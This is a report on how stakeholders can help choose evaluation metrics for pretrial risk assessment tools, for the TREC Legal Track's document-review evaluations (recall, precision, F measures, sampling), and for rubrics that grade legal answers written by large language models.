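- **Relevant tests.** A defender knew of no study of a popular gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic noise might confuse it. Others objected that people with an interest in selling or promoting the software had done the testing.
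- **The chance to try other assumptions.** Laboratories typically ran DNA software only on the prosecution's theory of the case. Defenders could ask for another run, but some laboratories would tell the prosecutor, which could reveal the defense strategy.
- **Expert help.** Many qualified people work for the software companies or the government. One defender said that having experts in the office made a "night and day" difference.

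They also wanted more measures than accuracy and the false positive rate, including error rates for results the software labels inconclusive. They expected disputes over what counts as an error. If a face search returns ten candidates and one is the right person, does that count as nine false positives or none? Pretrial tools raise similar questions. If the police arrest a released defendant and the prosecutor drops the charge a week later, the dataset may record a correct prediction, but the defender will probably call it a false positive.

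Lack of time also makes it hard for public defenders to take part. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanors per lawyer per year. A county that wants a defender to attend six meetings should pay someone to cover that defender's cases. It also needs to invite defendants separately because, as Jin and Salehi caution, defenders' views are not a substitute for those of the people they represent.

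### Missed dates, arrests and violence

In pretrial risk assessment, "risk" can refer to several events that differ in the harm they cause. A missed court date delays a case and may waste a witness's day. A new arrest could be for using drugs or for attempted murder. A violent crime injures someone. A group can't judge how bad a false negative is until it has chosen which of these events the tool should predict.

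Gouldin divides people who miss court into three groups. Some flee the jurisdiction. "Local absconders" stay but actively and persistently avoid the court. The rest account for "low-cost nonappearances," which are easier to prevent and do less damage. Few people who miss court have fled, yet lawyers and judges commonly use "flight risk" for all three groups. Gouldin found that no pretrial tool in use at the time predicted flight separately from other missed appearances, as did Robinson and Koepke.

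The difference between missing a court date and fleeing matters to anyone reading a flag. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and, as in the New Mexico data, 240 of them miss a date. A tool with 30 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate flags 72 of those 240, and 76 of the 760 who attend. Nearly half of its 148 flags are correct, which is respectable. Now suppose that one in twenty of the people who miss court has fled (an invented figure), and that the tool flags them at the same rate as the others who miss court. Only three or four of the 148 people flagged would have fled. A judge who treats the flag as a warning of flight would be wrong about 97 percent of the time.

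Predicting any rearrest has a similar problem. Most tools that Gouldin reviewed gave the same kind of warning about someone likely to use drugs as about someone likely to commit an assault. Of about eight tools in use in 2020, only the PSA and COMPAS had a separate score for violence. Violent rearrest is closer to what residents fear, but it is so rare that most flags for it are wrong. Participants therefore have to choose between an outcome common enough to predict with some precision and one serious enough to justify a restriction, and both rely on flawed arrest records.

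Some tools avoid choosing between missed court dates and arrests by combining them into one score for "pretrial failure," which is the worst option. Two defendants may both have a 30 percent score, one because he forgets appointments and the other because he keeps getting into fights. The first needs a text message reminder, which won't help the second. Gouldin adds that a combined score may lead judges to overestimate both risks, and that it can conflict with the law. In some detention decisions, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will not appear. In 2020, New York did not let judges consider public safety when they set bail or conditions, so a rearrest score would have been irrelevant there.

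The group should decide which events it wants to prevent before checking what the data record. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) likewise want stakeholders to discuss goals and risks before anyone looks at a dataset. According to Robinson and Koepke, communities worry most about violence, flight and the intimidation of witnesses or victims, but most tools predict none of these. If the closest available measure is any missed court date, the group can allow its use for sending reminders but not for justifying jail.

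It also has to decide how to describe the outcome. The civil rights coalition wants tools to predict only events before the case ends. It also wants them to report the chance of success, such as an 80 percent chance of attending every hearing, while most now report the chance of failure. The survey by Rodriguez and colleagues compared single numbers with ranges, so it does not show whether describing success instead of failure would help.

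### Who is at risk and who would benefit from help

Counties also use risk scores to decide who gets help or supervision, and here even a perfect prediction may pick the wrong people. Liu and colleagues distinguish between targeting people by *baseline risk*, their risk if nobody intervenes, and targeting them by how much the intervention would change their outcome. Let Y(0) be 1 if a defendant would miss court without help and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same with help, and let X be what the county knows about the defendant. The two rules are then:

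- **By risk:** help people for whom E[Y(0) | X] is above a threshold.
- **By benefit:** help people for whom E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] is above a threshold.

E[ ] means the average among people with the same known characteristics. Consider three invented defendants, for whom help means text reminders and a bus pass:

| Defendant | Chance of missing court without help | With help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
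| Has no phone and no fixed address | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Works changing shifts and forgets dates | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Has attended every earlier hearing | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

A county with enough money to help 100 people would prevent about 5 missed court dates by helping people like the first defendant and about 20 by helping people like the second. Improving the risk prediction would not change this, because the first defendant is in fact more likely to miss court.

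One unemployment program scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment services or training. Its model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but Liu and colleagues report that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

The evidence from courts is more mixed. Cook County, Illinois, used PSA scores for a time to recommend supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. The estimates suggest that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk people. But the average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic ones. Recommending supervision by risk alone would therefore put some people under surveillance even though they benefit less from it than others who are not selected.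 Liu and colleagues do not think these estimates are strong enough to settle policy.

Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Estimating it usually requires an experiment or strong assumptions. A group may decide to help the people in the worst position even if others would benefit more, which is a reasonable moral choice if the group makes it knowingly.

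Jail is a special case because a detained defendant can't skip a hearing or be arrested on the street. For those two outcomes, the benefit of detention almost equals the defendant's risk if released, so ranking defendants by risk gives nearly the same order as ranking them by benefit. This may be why risk prediction seems a natural fit for detention. But this calculation omits jail's other effects on defendants and their children, and any later crime that jail causes. Participants need to know which decision the score will inform before they choose the outcome it predicts.

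Helping defendants get to court also makes old predictions of missed court dates too high. Robinson and Koepke cite studies in which reminders reduced missed dates by as much as a third. If reminders had that full effect in a county where 24 percent of defendants missed court, the rate would fall to 16 percent, but a tool built on the older records would still predict 24 percent.

### The power to reject a tool

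Participants with the least power only give advice, which officials can ignore. Others choose among metrics or thresholds, as lawyers did in the TREC Legal Track. The strongest power is a veto over the tool itself. Without a veto, a committee has no formal way to object to every threshold, and a county could later present the committee's choice of threshold as approval of the tool.

The British workshop let participants express that objection but gave them no power to enforce it. Mixed groups considered 13 uses of AI in policing and rated them as low risk, medium risk (suitable only with rigorous checks), or unacceptable. Four of the six groups rated the prediction of reoffending, and all four found it unacceptable. No other use was unanimously rated unacceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues count three uses as rejected "outright," but that is too strong for the other two. Three groups rated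 predicting who will become a crime victim as medium risk, and two rated it unacceptable. Two groups rated advice on whether to continue an investigation as medium risk, and three rated it unacceptable. Every group that rated crime hotspot maps or live facial recognition called them medium risk.

Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that participants objected to how most tools were implemented, but that they objected to the idea of predicting reoffending at all. One comment they quote, that "bias issues are still baked into this," could equally be a complaint about data. Their conclusion is better supported by another quoted comment, which questioned whether the tool would prevent any reoffending. A more accurate score would not answer that question. Participants suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, perhaps housing or work. This is close to Liu and colleagues' distinction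 between risk and benefit, which participants reached without the mathematics.

Four worksheets from one day can't measure public opinion, and the British tools serve police and probation officers, not American bail judges. The organizers asked everyone to consider racial bias, which may have counted against this tool in particular. But half the participants came from the police, and people who refuse on principle to work with them were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues ask police forces and vendors not to cite the favorable ratings as community endorsement.

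The American civil rights coalition goes further and wants counties to release most defendants without using these tools. Where a tool is already in use, the coalition demands a funded and staffed community board that includes crime survivors, people affected by mass incarceration, defenders, judges, prosecutors and racial justice groups, with data scientists to support it. The board could pause or withdraw the tool, but only together with elected officials. The coalition wants any tool withdrawn if an independent audit finds that it has not reduced detention. It proposes no similar rule for a rise in violent crime, though some survivors on the board might want one.

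Supporters of the tools argue that judges without a score still predict danger by instinct and may overestimate it. They expect a tool to show that most defendants are safer than judges think, and so to reduce both jailing and racial disparities. In 2017, four organizations of defenders and defense lawyers called the tools a "necessary component of a fair pretrial release system." A year later, Brooklyn Defender Services and the Defender Association of Philadelphia signed the coalition's statement against them. Because defenders disagree, a county that invites only one can't assume it has heard the full range of defense views.

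In 2019, Robinson and Koepke, who had helped develop the coalition's statement, found no evidence that the tools made the public less safe, but also no clear evidence of large and lasting reductions in jailing. Counties usually change many other practices when they adopt a tool, so the tool's own effect is hard to isolate. The coalition prefers automatic release for broad categories of charges, with careful hearings for the few remaining defendants. This gives communities a serious alternative to using a score.

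The effect of rejecting a tool depends on what replaces it. In 2018, California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. The next day, according to Gouldin, a coalition of bail companies began a referendum campaign, for which it raised about $3 million. Many reformers had already withdrawn their support because the law gave judges too much freedom to detain people. Voters rejected the law in 2020 as Proposition 25, and California kept cash bail, which the civil rights groups also wanted to end. A ballot on a tool should therefore state what will replace it if voters reject it, and the county should say beforehand whether the result is binding.

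## How lawyers and computer scientists chose metrics for document review

Lawyers had more say over the TREC Legal Track, which ran from 2006 to 2011, than stakeholders usually have over an evaluation, partly because a lawyer had proposed it. The idea grew out of *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, a racketeering case the Justice Department brought during the Clinton administration. Philip Morris sent the government a 1,726-paragraph request for documents, and the government had about 20 million White House emails to search. Keyword searches found about 200,000 emails, which 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading. They had no time left to check even a sample of the other 19.8 million.

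Jason Baron, the director of litigation at the National Archives, disliked how many irrelevant emails the keywords flagged, but he worried more about the relevant ones they missed, which he later called the "dark matter" of discovery. He wanted a better search method and a way to tell whether a method was better. He took the problem to Ellen Voorhees, who ran the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-technology evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He then drafted a proposal for a legal track with Douglas Oard, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and brought in the Sedona Conference, a think tank for litigators.

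Delgado and colleagues reconstructed this history from 102 documents and seven interviews. They describe the process as co-design, a term the people involved never used. All seven interviewees had coordinated the track, so the study has no interviews with people who only competed in it or labeled documents for it. The study's first author had also played a small part in one company's entries. However, readers can check much of the account against the scores, rules and disputes that the track published.

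### Staging a lawsuit

The first test collection was nearly 7 million documents that tobacco companies had released in lawsuits brought by several states. In 2009 the organizers added emails from Enron, because the tobacco papers contained few emails and real cases involved many. Lawyers from the Sedona Conference wrote complaints for fictional lawsuits over matters such as insider trading and deceptive advertising, and then wrote the document requests that would follow from those complaints.

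The requests were as vague as real ones. One from 2008 asked for all documents about "in-store" or other retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes, without saying what counted as a campaign. Another asked for documents about payments to foreign officials, without saying whether legitimate payments counted. Computer scientists who were used to precise search queries found this hard. They also had to get used to finding "all" the documents on a subject, as discovery requests usually require, when people searching the web are often happy with a few good results.

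At first, teams ran their systems on the requests and volunteers labeled a selection of the results, as in an ordinary benchmark. But relevance in a lawsuit depends on what the lawyer in charge thinks the request means, and the teams had no such lawyer to ask until the organizers provided one in 2008.

### The Topic Authority

The new rules appeared in the TREC Legal Track's *TREC-2008 Legal Track Interactive Task*. Each request now had a *Topic Authority*, a litigator who played the senior lawyer responsible for answering it. The guidelines asked for partner-level attorneys who had vouched in court for the completeness of a real production. The competing teams played the outside company that such a lawyer hires, and their job was to reproduce that one lawyer's idea of relevance across the whole collection. It worked like this:

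1. The team read the complaint and the request, then questioned the Topic Authority by phone, email or online meeting for up to ten hours. The Topic Authority did not volunteer one team's discoveries to another.
2. The team searched by any method it liked and marked every document as relevant or not.
3. The organizers drew a sample, and reviewers, many of them law students, labeled it under the Topic Authority's guidance.
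4. The team saw where the reviewers disagreed with it and could appeal, but mainly where a label contradicted something the Topic Authority had already said. A difference of interpretation was no ground for appeal, because the team should have asked about it earlier.
5. The Topic Authority ruled on the appeals, and the organizers calculated the scores.

The scores for the retail marketing request seemed to show that talking to the lawyer helped teams find more of the relevant documents. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, reports that a search company named H5 used 485 of the 600 minutes it was allowed with the lawyer. H5 found 62 percent of the relevant documents, and 81 percent of what it submitted was relevant. The other three teams used between 5 and 105 minutes. Their precision was nearly as high, but they found only 3, 6 and 16 percent of the relevant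 documents.

That is one successful team, though, and it may have been better at searching as well as at asking. Across all the 2008 entries from teams that could consult a Topic Authority, the correlation between time spent and overall score was 0.93, but H5 was the only team that had spent much time. The next year had 11 teams and many more entries. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, found a correlation of only 0.42, with a margin of error that included zero. (Bruce Hedin, one of the coordinators, worked for H5. The report states that he took no part in the company's entries.)

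The seven Topic Authorities from 2009 thought that good questions mattered more than long conversations. In reflections published by the TREC Legal Track, they praised teams that asked increasingly precise questions, including questions about borderline cases. They found it much easier to rule on a particular document than on a category in the abstract, and they preferred the phone to email. Many teams had barely looked at the collection before asking anything. Some had come to test a single technique and were not really trying to answer the request. The lawyers suggested requiring an opening call, which would be a sensible rule for any evaluation of this kind.

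### Matching the metrics to a lawyer's duties

A lawyer who signs off on a production has decided which documents to hand over. The organizers therefore scored each team on a yes-or-no decision for every document. Even a perfect ranking was not enough, because somebody still had to choose the threshold.

The TREC Legal Track guidelines start from two questions that a lawyer will have about the result. The first, which concerns recall, is whether it contains a high proportion of the material the lawyer is looking for, so that the lawyer can meet their obligations and answer a challenge from the other side. The second, which concerns precision, is whether it limits the amount of irrelevant material the lawyer has to review. Challenges usually concern the documents the lawyer kept back, since that is where a missing document would be. The documents handed over cause trouble only when a party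 produces far too many.

Recall and precision were already standard measures in search research. Lawyers contributed the reasons for using them, and those reasons gave the numbers a meaning in court. Lawyers also supplied the definition of a relevant document, and neither measure can be calculated without it.

The organizers wanted a single number as well, for comparing teams, and chose the *F measure*. Its general form, where P is precision and R is recall, is:

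F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The value of β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. The effect is easier to see when the same formula uses counts of documents:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Each missed relevant document (FN) has β² times the weight of each irrelevant document retrieved (FP). The organizers chose β = 1, which gives the two equal weight. This is the *balanced F measure*, or F1. With β = 2, a missed document has four times the weight of an irrelevant one.

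### Whether equal weights fit

Delgado and colleagues report that the coordinators had understood from the beginning that recall should always come before precision in discovery. F1, however, weights the two equally. The reason given in the guidelines is that their relative importance varies by case, so no unequal weighting would suit every case. This isn't a very good defense, because equal weights don't suit every case either. If recall matters more in most cases, a β somewhat above 1 would be a better compromise.

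The difference can change which entry ranks first. In the table below, the first two rows are an invented example from the guidelines, and the last two are real entries from 2009 for a request about energy schedules and bids. The F2 scores were calculated for this report from the published recall and precision.

| Entry | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented team A | 48.6% | 79.6% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
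| Invented team B | 77.8% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Equivio | 46.3% | 91.5% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Clearwell | 67.3% | 32.1% | 0.43 | 0.55 |

In an invented example, team A misses more than half of the relevant documents and team B misses fewer than a quarter, but their F1 scores are almost the same. Equivio scores much higher than Clearwell on F1 but lower on F2. Clearwell moves ahead once β² exceeds 3, which means that a missed relevant document counts more than three times as much as a retrieved irrelevant one.

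According to the published estimates, Clearwell found roughly 5,600 more relevant messages than Equivio but submitted about 39,000 more irrelevant ones. Few lawyers would know what value of β² they want, but they could say whether finding each extra relevant message is worth reading about seven extra irrelevant ones. Their answer would depend on how much money was at stake and who was paying the readers.

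Raising β, however, rewards teams for handing over everything. For the retail marketing request, a team that submitted the entire tobacco collection would have had perfect recall, 12 percent precision and an F1 of 0.21, which is higher than two of the four participating teams scored. Its F2 would have been 0.40, higher than every team's except H5's, even though giving the other side 7 million mostly irrelevant documents is poor practice.

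A minimum recall would fit the coordinators' stated priority better than any version of F. They could have required, say, 70 percent and then ranked the teams that reached it by precision. The coordinators always published recall and precision beside F1, so anyone who disagrees with how F1 weights them can redo the ranking.

The 2008 track's fully automatic task also had teams choose their own cutoff for each request, which proved difficult. The entry with the best average F1 contained 100,000 documents for every request, the most the rules allowed. Oard and colleagues wrote that this "probably isn't a generally applicable thresholding approach."

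### Counting the documents that everyone missed

Precision is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the documents the team submitted. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the total number of relevant documents, including those nobody found.

TREC's other tracks usually relied on *pooling*, in which assessors judged only documents that at least one team had submitted, and the organizers treated the rest as irrelevant. This works fairly well if the teams together find nearly all the relevant documents. Otherwise, the ones they miss aren't counted as relevant, and every team's recall looks too high. The Legal Track's coordinators therefore also sampled the documents that every team had rejected.

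An invented case shows the method. A company has a million documents. Its software selects 40,000 to produce, of which 30,000 are relevant, and discards the other 960,000. Lawyers then read a random sample of 2,400 discarded documents and find 24 relevant ones, or 1 percent. If the same share holds for the whole discard pile:

Missed documents = 960,000 × 0.01 = 9,600

Recall = 30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 9,600) = 76%

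Pooling would have put the company's recall at 100 percent, since no other team had found anything in the discard pile.

The share of relevant documents in the sample may differ from the true share. With 24 relevant documents in 2,400, the usual 95 percent interval for the share runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 percent. That puts the number of missed documents between 5,800 and 13,400, and recall between 69 and 84 percent. This treats the 30,000 as exactly known. If it is also an estimate, the recall range is wider. A sample four times as large with the same share of relevant documents would narrow the recall range to 72 to 80 percent. The 2008 volunteers reviewed about 21.5 documents an hour in the automatic task. At that speed, the smaller sample would take 112 hours to read and the larger one about 450.

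A party that wants to look thorough may prefer to report only that 99 percent of the discarded documents were irrelevant. Recall could still be low, because it also depends on how many relevant documents the party found. If the company had found only 5,000 relevant documents and the discard pile were the same, its recall would be 34 percent.

For the track's retail marketing request, the organizers sorted the documents into 32 groups by which of five sets of results included them, then sampled from the groups. The largest group contained 5.7 million documents that appeared in none of the five sets. Based on the sample, about 211,000 of these were relevant, out of some 787,000 relevant documents in the whole collection. Leaving out this group, as pooling does, would have raised H5's measured recall from 62 percent to about 85 percent.

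However, estimates from a sample depend on accurate labels. In that largest group, each relevant document in the sample represented about 3,500 in the collection. Reviewers originally marked 111 sampled documents as relevant, and appeals to the Topic Authority reduced this to 60. Without the appeals, the estimate of relevant documents that everyone had missed would have been nearly twice as high.

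Many of the missed documents were also bad scans, which the teams' software received as garbled text while the reviewers could look at the original image. Among documents with fairly clean text, H5's recall was 79 percent. Collections of mainly email and other digital files would have far fewer bad scans, so the lower figure probably understates the recall H5's method could achieve for a client.

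### Mistakes by human reviewers

The organizers had added appeals to correct occasional labeling errors. In 2008 the teams appealed 966 labels, and the Topic Authorities reversed 762 of them. In 2009 every team that appealed won at least 70 percent of its appeals on each request. The 2009 Topic Authorities wrote that the reviewers had made "many flagrant errors" and that some Topic Authorities now had less confidence in human review.

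In 2009, one reviewer marked 64 percent of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9 percent for the other batches. This person may have been looking for documents on any of the seven requests, and the organizers threw the batch out. Less extreme disagreement was common. In 2008, new volunteers relabeled 116 documents that earlier volunteers had called relevant, and agreed about only 58 percent of them. The new volunteers also marked 18 percent of a second set as relevant, though earlier volunteers had called all the documents in that set irrelevant.

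Teams appealed the labels they expected to overturn, so the success rate of appeals is not the error rate for all labels. The 762 reversals in 2008 were under 6 percent of the sampled labels. The true number of errors was probably higher, because a team had no reason to appeal a wrong label that improved its score. Many of the reviewers were volunteers, often students, though professional review firms labeled three of the seven requests in 2009.

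Relying on appeals made the scores depend on how much effort each team put into appealing. Teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements gained more, though these were often the teams that had understood the request best. On one 2009 request hardly anyone appealed, and the organizers declared the results unreliable. Hedin and colleagues wanted later rounds to depend less on the teams' initiative, for example by having the Topic Authority recheck a random sample of labels whether or not anyone had appealed.

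These errors changed the argument for automation. Lawyers had treated human review as the gold standard and software as a cheaper substitute. Maura Grossman, who had been both a Topic Authority and a coordinator, was first author of a *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology* article that used the track's results to argue that technology-assisted review could also be more effective than human review. Delgado and colleagues report that the article became the standard reference for litigants who needed scientific support for the method.

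Only 5 of the 24 entries in 2009 reached an estimated recall of 70 percent, and some did terribly. The results support the claim that a good team with good software can do very well, but they give lawyers no reason to trust a product merely because it uses machine learning.

### How the metrics reached the courts

Judges took an interest in the track before it had produced many results. In May 2008, Judge Grimm wrote in *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* that the track could be expected to identify reliable search methods, and that following its recommendations would support a party's claim to have searched reasonably. Oard and colleagues quoted this with some surprise and declined to say whether their results so far met the judge's expectations. By 2011, Judge Andrew Peck of New York was using the track's vocabulary. He wrote that if someone challenged the software in his court, he might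 care less about the science inside it than about whether it found documents "with reasonably high recall and high precision."

This gave the two sides in a lawsuit something new to negotiate about. They had often bargained over search terms, and the track had lawyers act this out for its requests. The person playing the defendant proposed a keyword query, the plaintiff replied with a broader one, and they worked toward a compromise. The organizers then measured what each query would have found. These are averages over 26 requests from 2008:

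| Query | Documents found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 4% | 41% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 43% | 23% |
| First agreement | 93,190 | 33% | 24% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 24% | 28% |

The query the negotiators first agreed on missed two thirds of the relevant documents. The final query missed even more, partly because the organizers needed each query to return between 100 and 100,000 documents. The plaintiffs' much broader proposal would still have missed over half. Neither side could know this while bargaining, because recall can't be determined from a list of keywords alone.

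A recall target lets the parties negotiate over the result instead. But high recall can come with very low precision, as it did in the airline antitrust case. Parties who want to agree on a target need to settle several other things first.

Lawyers and computer scientists have to decide which documents count in the total when they measure recall. In 2009 the company ZL Technologies answered the same request twice. Its recall was 17.5 percent when it searched the whole collection and 2.9 percent when it searched only certain employees' mailboxes. If a party measures recall only on the documents left after narrowing the collection, its figure does not reflect the relevant documents that the narrowing removed.

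They also need to say whether the estimate or the lower limit of its interval has to reach the target. With a target of 75 percent, the invented company above passes on its estimate of 76 percent but fails on its lower limit of 69 percent. A small sample can pass the first test by luck, but the second test makes the producing party pay for a larger sample or a more complete search. In a small case, that cost may be out of proportion to the money in dispute, and a party that demands too much may have to pay for it, as the plaintiff did in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*.

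Someone then has to label the sample, preferably without knowing which documents the software rejected. If six of the 24 documents labeled relevant in the invented sample were actually irrelevant, correcting the labels would raise the estimated recall from 76 to 81 percent. The producing party's own lawyers have more reason to look for these mistakes than for relevant documents mislabeled as irrelevant. The other side could ask to see the relevant documents from the discard sample, or both sides could appoint a neutral reviewer for the doubtful ones.

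*Overview of the TREC 2011 Legal Track* (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, 2011) reports that in the Legal Track's last year, teams could ask the Topic Authority to rule on up to 1,000 documents for each request and had to estimate every document's probability of being relevant. The emphasis on recall continued in TREC's later Total Recall Track, which covered medical reviews as well as lawsuits. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes that track's aim as achieving recall as close to 100 percent as practicable, with a human assessor involved throughout.

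### Why it worked, and who was missing

The Legal Track took six years and a lot of unpaid work. In 2009 alone, reviewers labeled 49,285 documents for the seven requests, which would take about 2,300 hours at the pace of the 2008 volunteers. Senior litigators also gave their time. Delgado and colleagues doubt that most communities could sustain this without funding and some incentive for researchers, who have to spend years on problems their own field may not reward.

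The lawyers and computer scientists also met as equals. Both came from prestigious professions, and the rules let the lawyers decide what was correct. Topic Authorities felt free to scold the teams for poor planning. A former detainee on a county committee would have much less standing, even with a ten-hour allowance for questions.

Lawyers also already had a professional duty to make a reasonable search and an established idea of what relevance meant, so they and the computer scientists only had to express these in numbers. In pretrial risk assessment, people who disagree about whether a 30 percent chance of rearrest justifies jail have no agreed duty to start from.

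Hidden errors were also easier to check for in document review than in pretrial detention, because the discarded documents were still there and anyone could open a sample of them. A court could check for needless detentions in the same way only by releasing some of the people it had intended to detain.

Delgado and colleagues note that the track included no one from civil society to speak for the people who might sue or be sued. The design also favored one side of the lawsuit. The Topic Authority played the lawyer for the party producing the documents, and Oard and colleagues acknowledge that such a lawyer may take a narrow view of relevance for strategic reasons. The requesting side had helped negotiate the keywords but had no say in what counted as relevant. A team that reproduced the Topic Authority's view exactly would score 100 percent recall, even if the plaintiff would have called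 hundreds of the rejected documents relevant.

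## Setting quality criteria for tools that write legal answers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft letters, summarize cases and advise people who have no lawyer. Their answers are harder to evaluate than the documents in the TREC Legal Track, which lawyers only had to mark as relevant or not. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice gets several paragraphs, which nobody can grade simply as right or wrong.

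Before evaluators can count errors in written legal answers, they have to write down what a good answer contains and how much each part matters, because a written answer has no score to compare with a threshold. Two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, since one might explain how to fill in a court form and another might send a tenant to a legal aid office that will do it. Errors also differ in seriousness, and a wrong filing deadline deserves a larger penalty than a clumsy phrase.

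### What researchers usually measure

*A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law that appeared between March 2023 and early 2025. The most common metric was F1, used in 41 percent of the papers, followed by recall, accuracy and precision, each used in 30 to 32 percent. These metrics suit tasks with fixed labels, such as sorting contract clauses by type. To use them on a written answer, researchers first have to convert the text into a label, and how they convert it can change the result a great deal. In a question-answering test that the review cites, precision was 35 percent when the text had to match the expected answer exactly and 81 percent when it only had to match loosely.

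A few papers used ROUGE (8.5 percent) or BLEU (6.4 percent), which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "You have 10 days to respond." The answer "You have 30 days to respond" shares five of its six words, but a tenant who relied on it could lose the case. "File your answer within ten days" is correct but shares only one word.

Kelsall and colleagues wanted metrics that reflect what users need in practice, and concluded that most of the studies lacked them. They give no direct count, but report that 80.7 percent of the papers used quantitative metrics, while 35.7 percent used any qualitative evaluation, in which people judge the answers. (Elsewhere they count only 28 qualitative papers, which would be 20 percent.) Even these figures make the field look better than it is, because the people judging were seldom the people who would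 use the tool. Among the 28 papers, 58 percent relied at least partly on the researchers themselves, 34 percent on legal professionals and 16 percent on law students. Professionals who took part usually only graded the output and had no say in what the grades measured.

### The Stanford criteria

One exception that Kelsall and colleagues single out is the work of Margaret Hagan, who directs the Stanford Legal Design Lab. In 2023 Hagan proposed 22 criteria for judging an answer to someone's question about a civil legal problem, such as eviction, debt or domestic violence. Legal aid lawyers, staff of courthouse self-help centers and administrators of legal help websites reviewed the list. The Lab then interviewed more experts and members of the public, and Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* now has 24 criteria in six groups:

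| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Plain language; uncluttered design; empathy; nothing offensive or hateful; encouragement to act |
| Coverage | Specific to the user's jurisdiction; clear steps; explanation of the law; referrals to services; forms and tools; citations to law; questions that draw out missing facts |
| Content quality | Thoroughness; understanding of the problem; not generic; no misstatement of procedure; no misstatement of law; no misstatement of forms or tools |
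| Source | Run by legal experts; nonprofit or government; local |
| Informed use | Advice to speak to a lawyer; warning of possible mistakes |
| Equity | No demographic bias |

The Stanford Legal Design Lab also built a rating game, described in its *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*. Justice professionals graded AI answers to real people's questions and explained their grades aloud as they went. This is a good way to write a rubric, because experts often can't state their standards until they see an answer that fails to meet them.

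In *Measuring What Matters*, Hagan summarizes a later round of this research. Forty-six community members tried AI legal help tools and gave feedback, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria by importance, and legal experts graded real AI answers. The sharpest conflict was over disclaimers, which lawyers and regulators routinely call essential. Hagan found that too many of them can discourage people from acting, and most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult. Both the professionals in the study and the public ranked citations low, although legal experts often assume that an answer needs them to be credible. Citations still help a tenant who wants to check an answer or show the landlord that the law is on their side.

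Experts have also differed over how much help a tool should give. In workshops that Kelsall and colleagues describe, small groups of legal experts compared possible replies ranging from refusal to detailed advice. Difficult points included whether a tool should give personal advice beyond general legal information and whether it should ask follow-up questions.

The experts in Hagan's study thought the most harmful mistakes were procedural ones, such as a wrong filing deadline, court name or legal step. They also considered a partly true answer more dangerous than a completely wrong one, because people tend to believe an answer that sounds authoritative. Even a fully accurate answer can do harm. For example, tenants in many states may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure slightly wrong can face eviction, so a good answer includes that warning.

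Hagan argues that clear steps can matter more than perfect precision, and gives the example of an answer that tells the tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days." That example fits badly with the finding about deadlines. A tenant with a five-day deadline would be better off with a vaguer answer that said to call the court today. Favoring clear steps is sensible, but the advice shouldn't extend to deadlines.

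A mistake also doesn't always lead to harm. In a draft protocol, the Stanford Legal Design Lab imagines a tenant who shows the landlord a chatbot's false claim that tenants get 60 days to pay overdue rent. The landlord believes it and waits. The protocol, which borrows from medical safety research, therefore records the mistake and the harm separately. A rubric can record only mistakes, so recording harm requires finding out later what happened to the tenant.

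### Turning a rubric into a score

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A tenant has received eviction papers and has 10 days to file an answer with the court. Tool A writes a kind, clear reply with numbered steps, the right form and a legal aid phone number, but gives the deadline as 30 days. Tool B gives the correct deadline and the right form in stiff legal language, with incomplete steps and the name of a legal aid office but no number. A grader gives each answer 0 to 2 points on six criteria:

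| Criterion | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline and procedure | 0 | 2 |
| Clear steps | 2 | 1 |
| Right court form | 2 | 2 |
| Referral to legal aid | 2 | 1 |
| Plain language | 2 | 1 |
| Empathy | 2 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Total with procedure counted five times | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

With equal weights, Tool A scores much higher, although a tenant who trusts it will probably lose the case by default. If procedure counts five times as much as each other criterion, Tool B scores higher. The order changes at a weight of 2.5, so the evaluators only have to agree on whether the deadline matters more than 2.5 times as much as, say, plain language.

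*AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford course in which five student teams built tools with three legal aid organizations. One team, which was building a telephone intake system, concluded that equal weighting is "a hidden assumption that is usually wrong." It also recommended keeping some failures out of the average and giving them separate pass-or-fail tests, because a pleasant voice, for example, does not make up for turning away an eligible caller.

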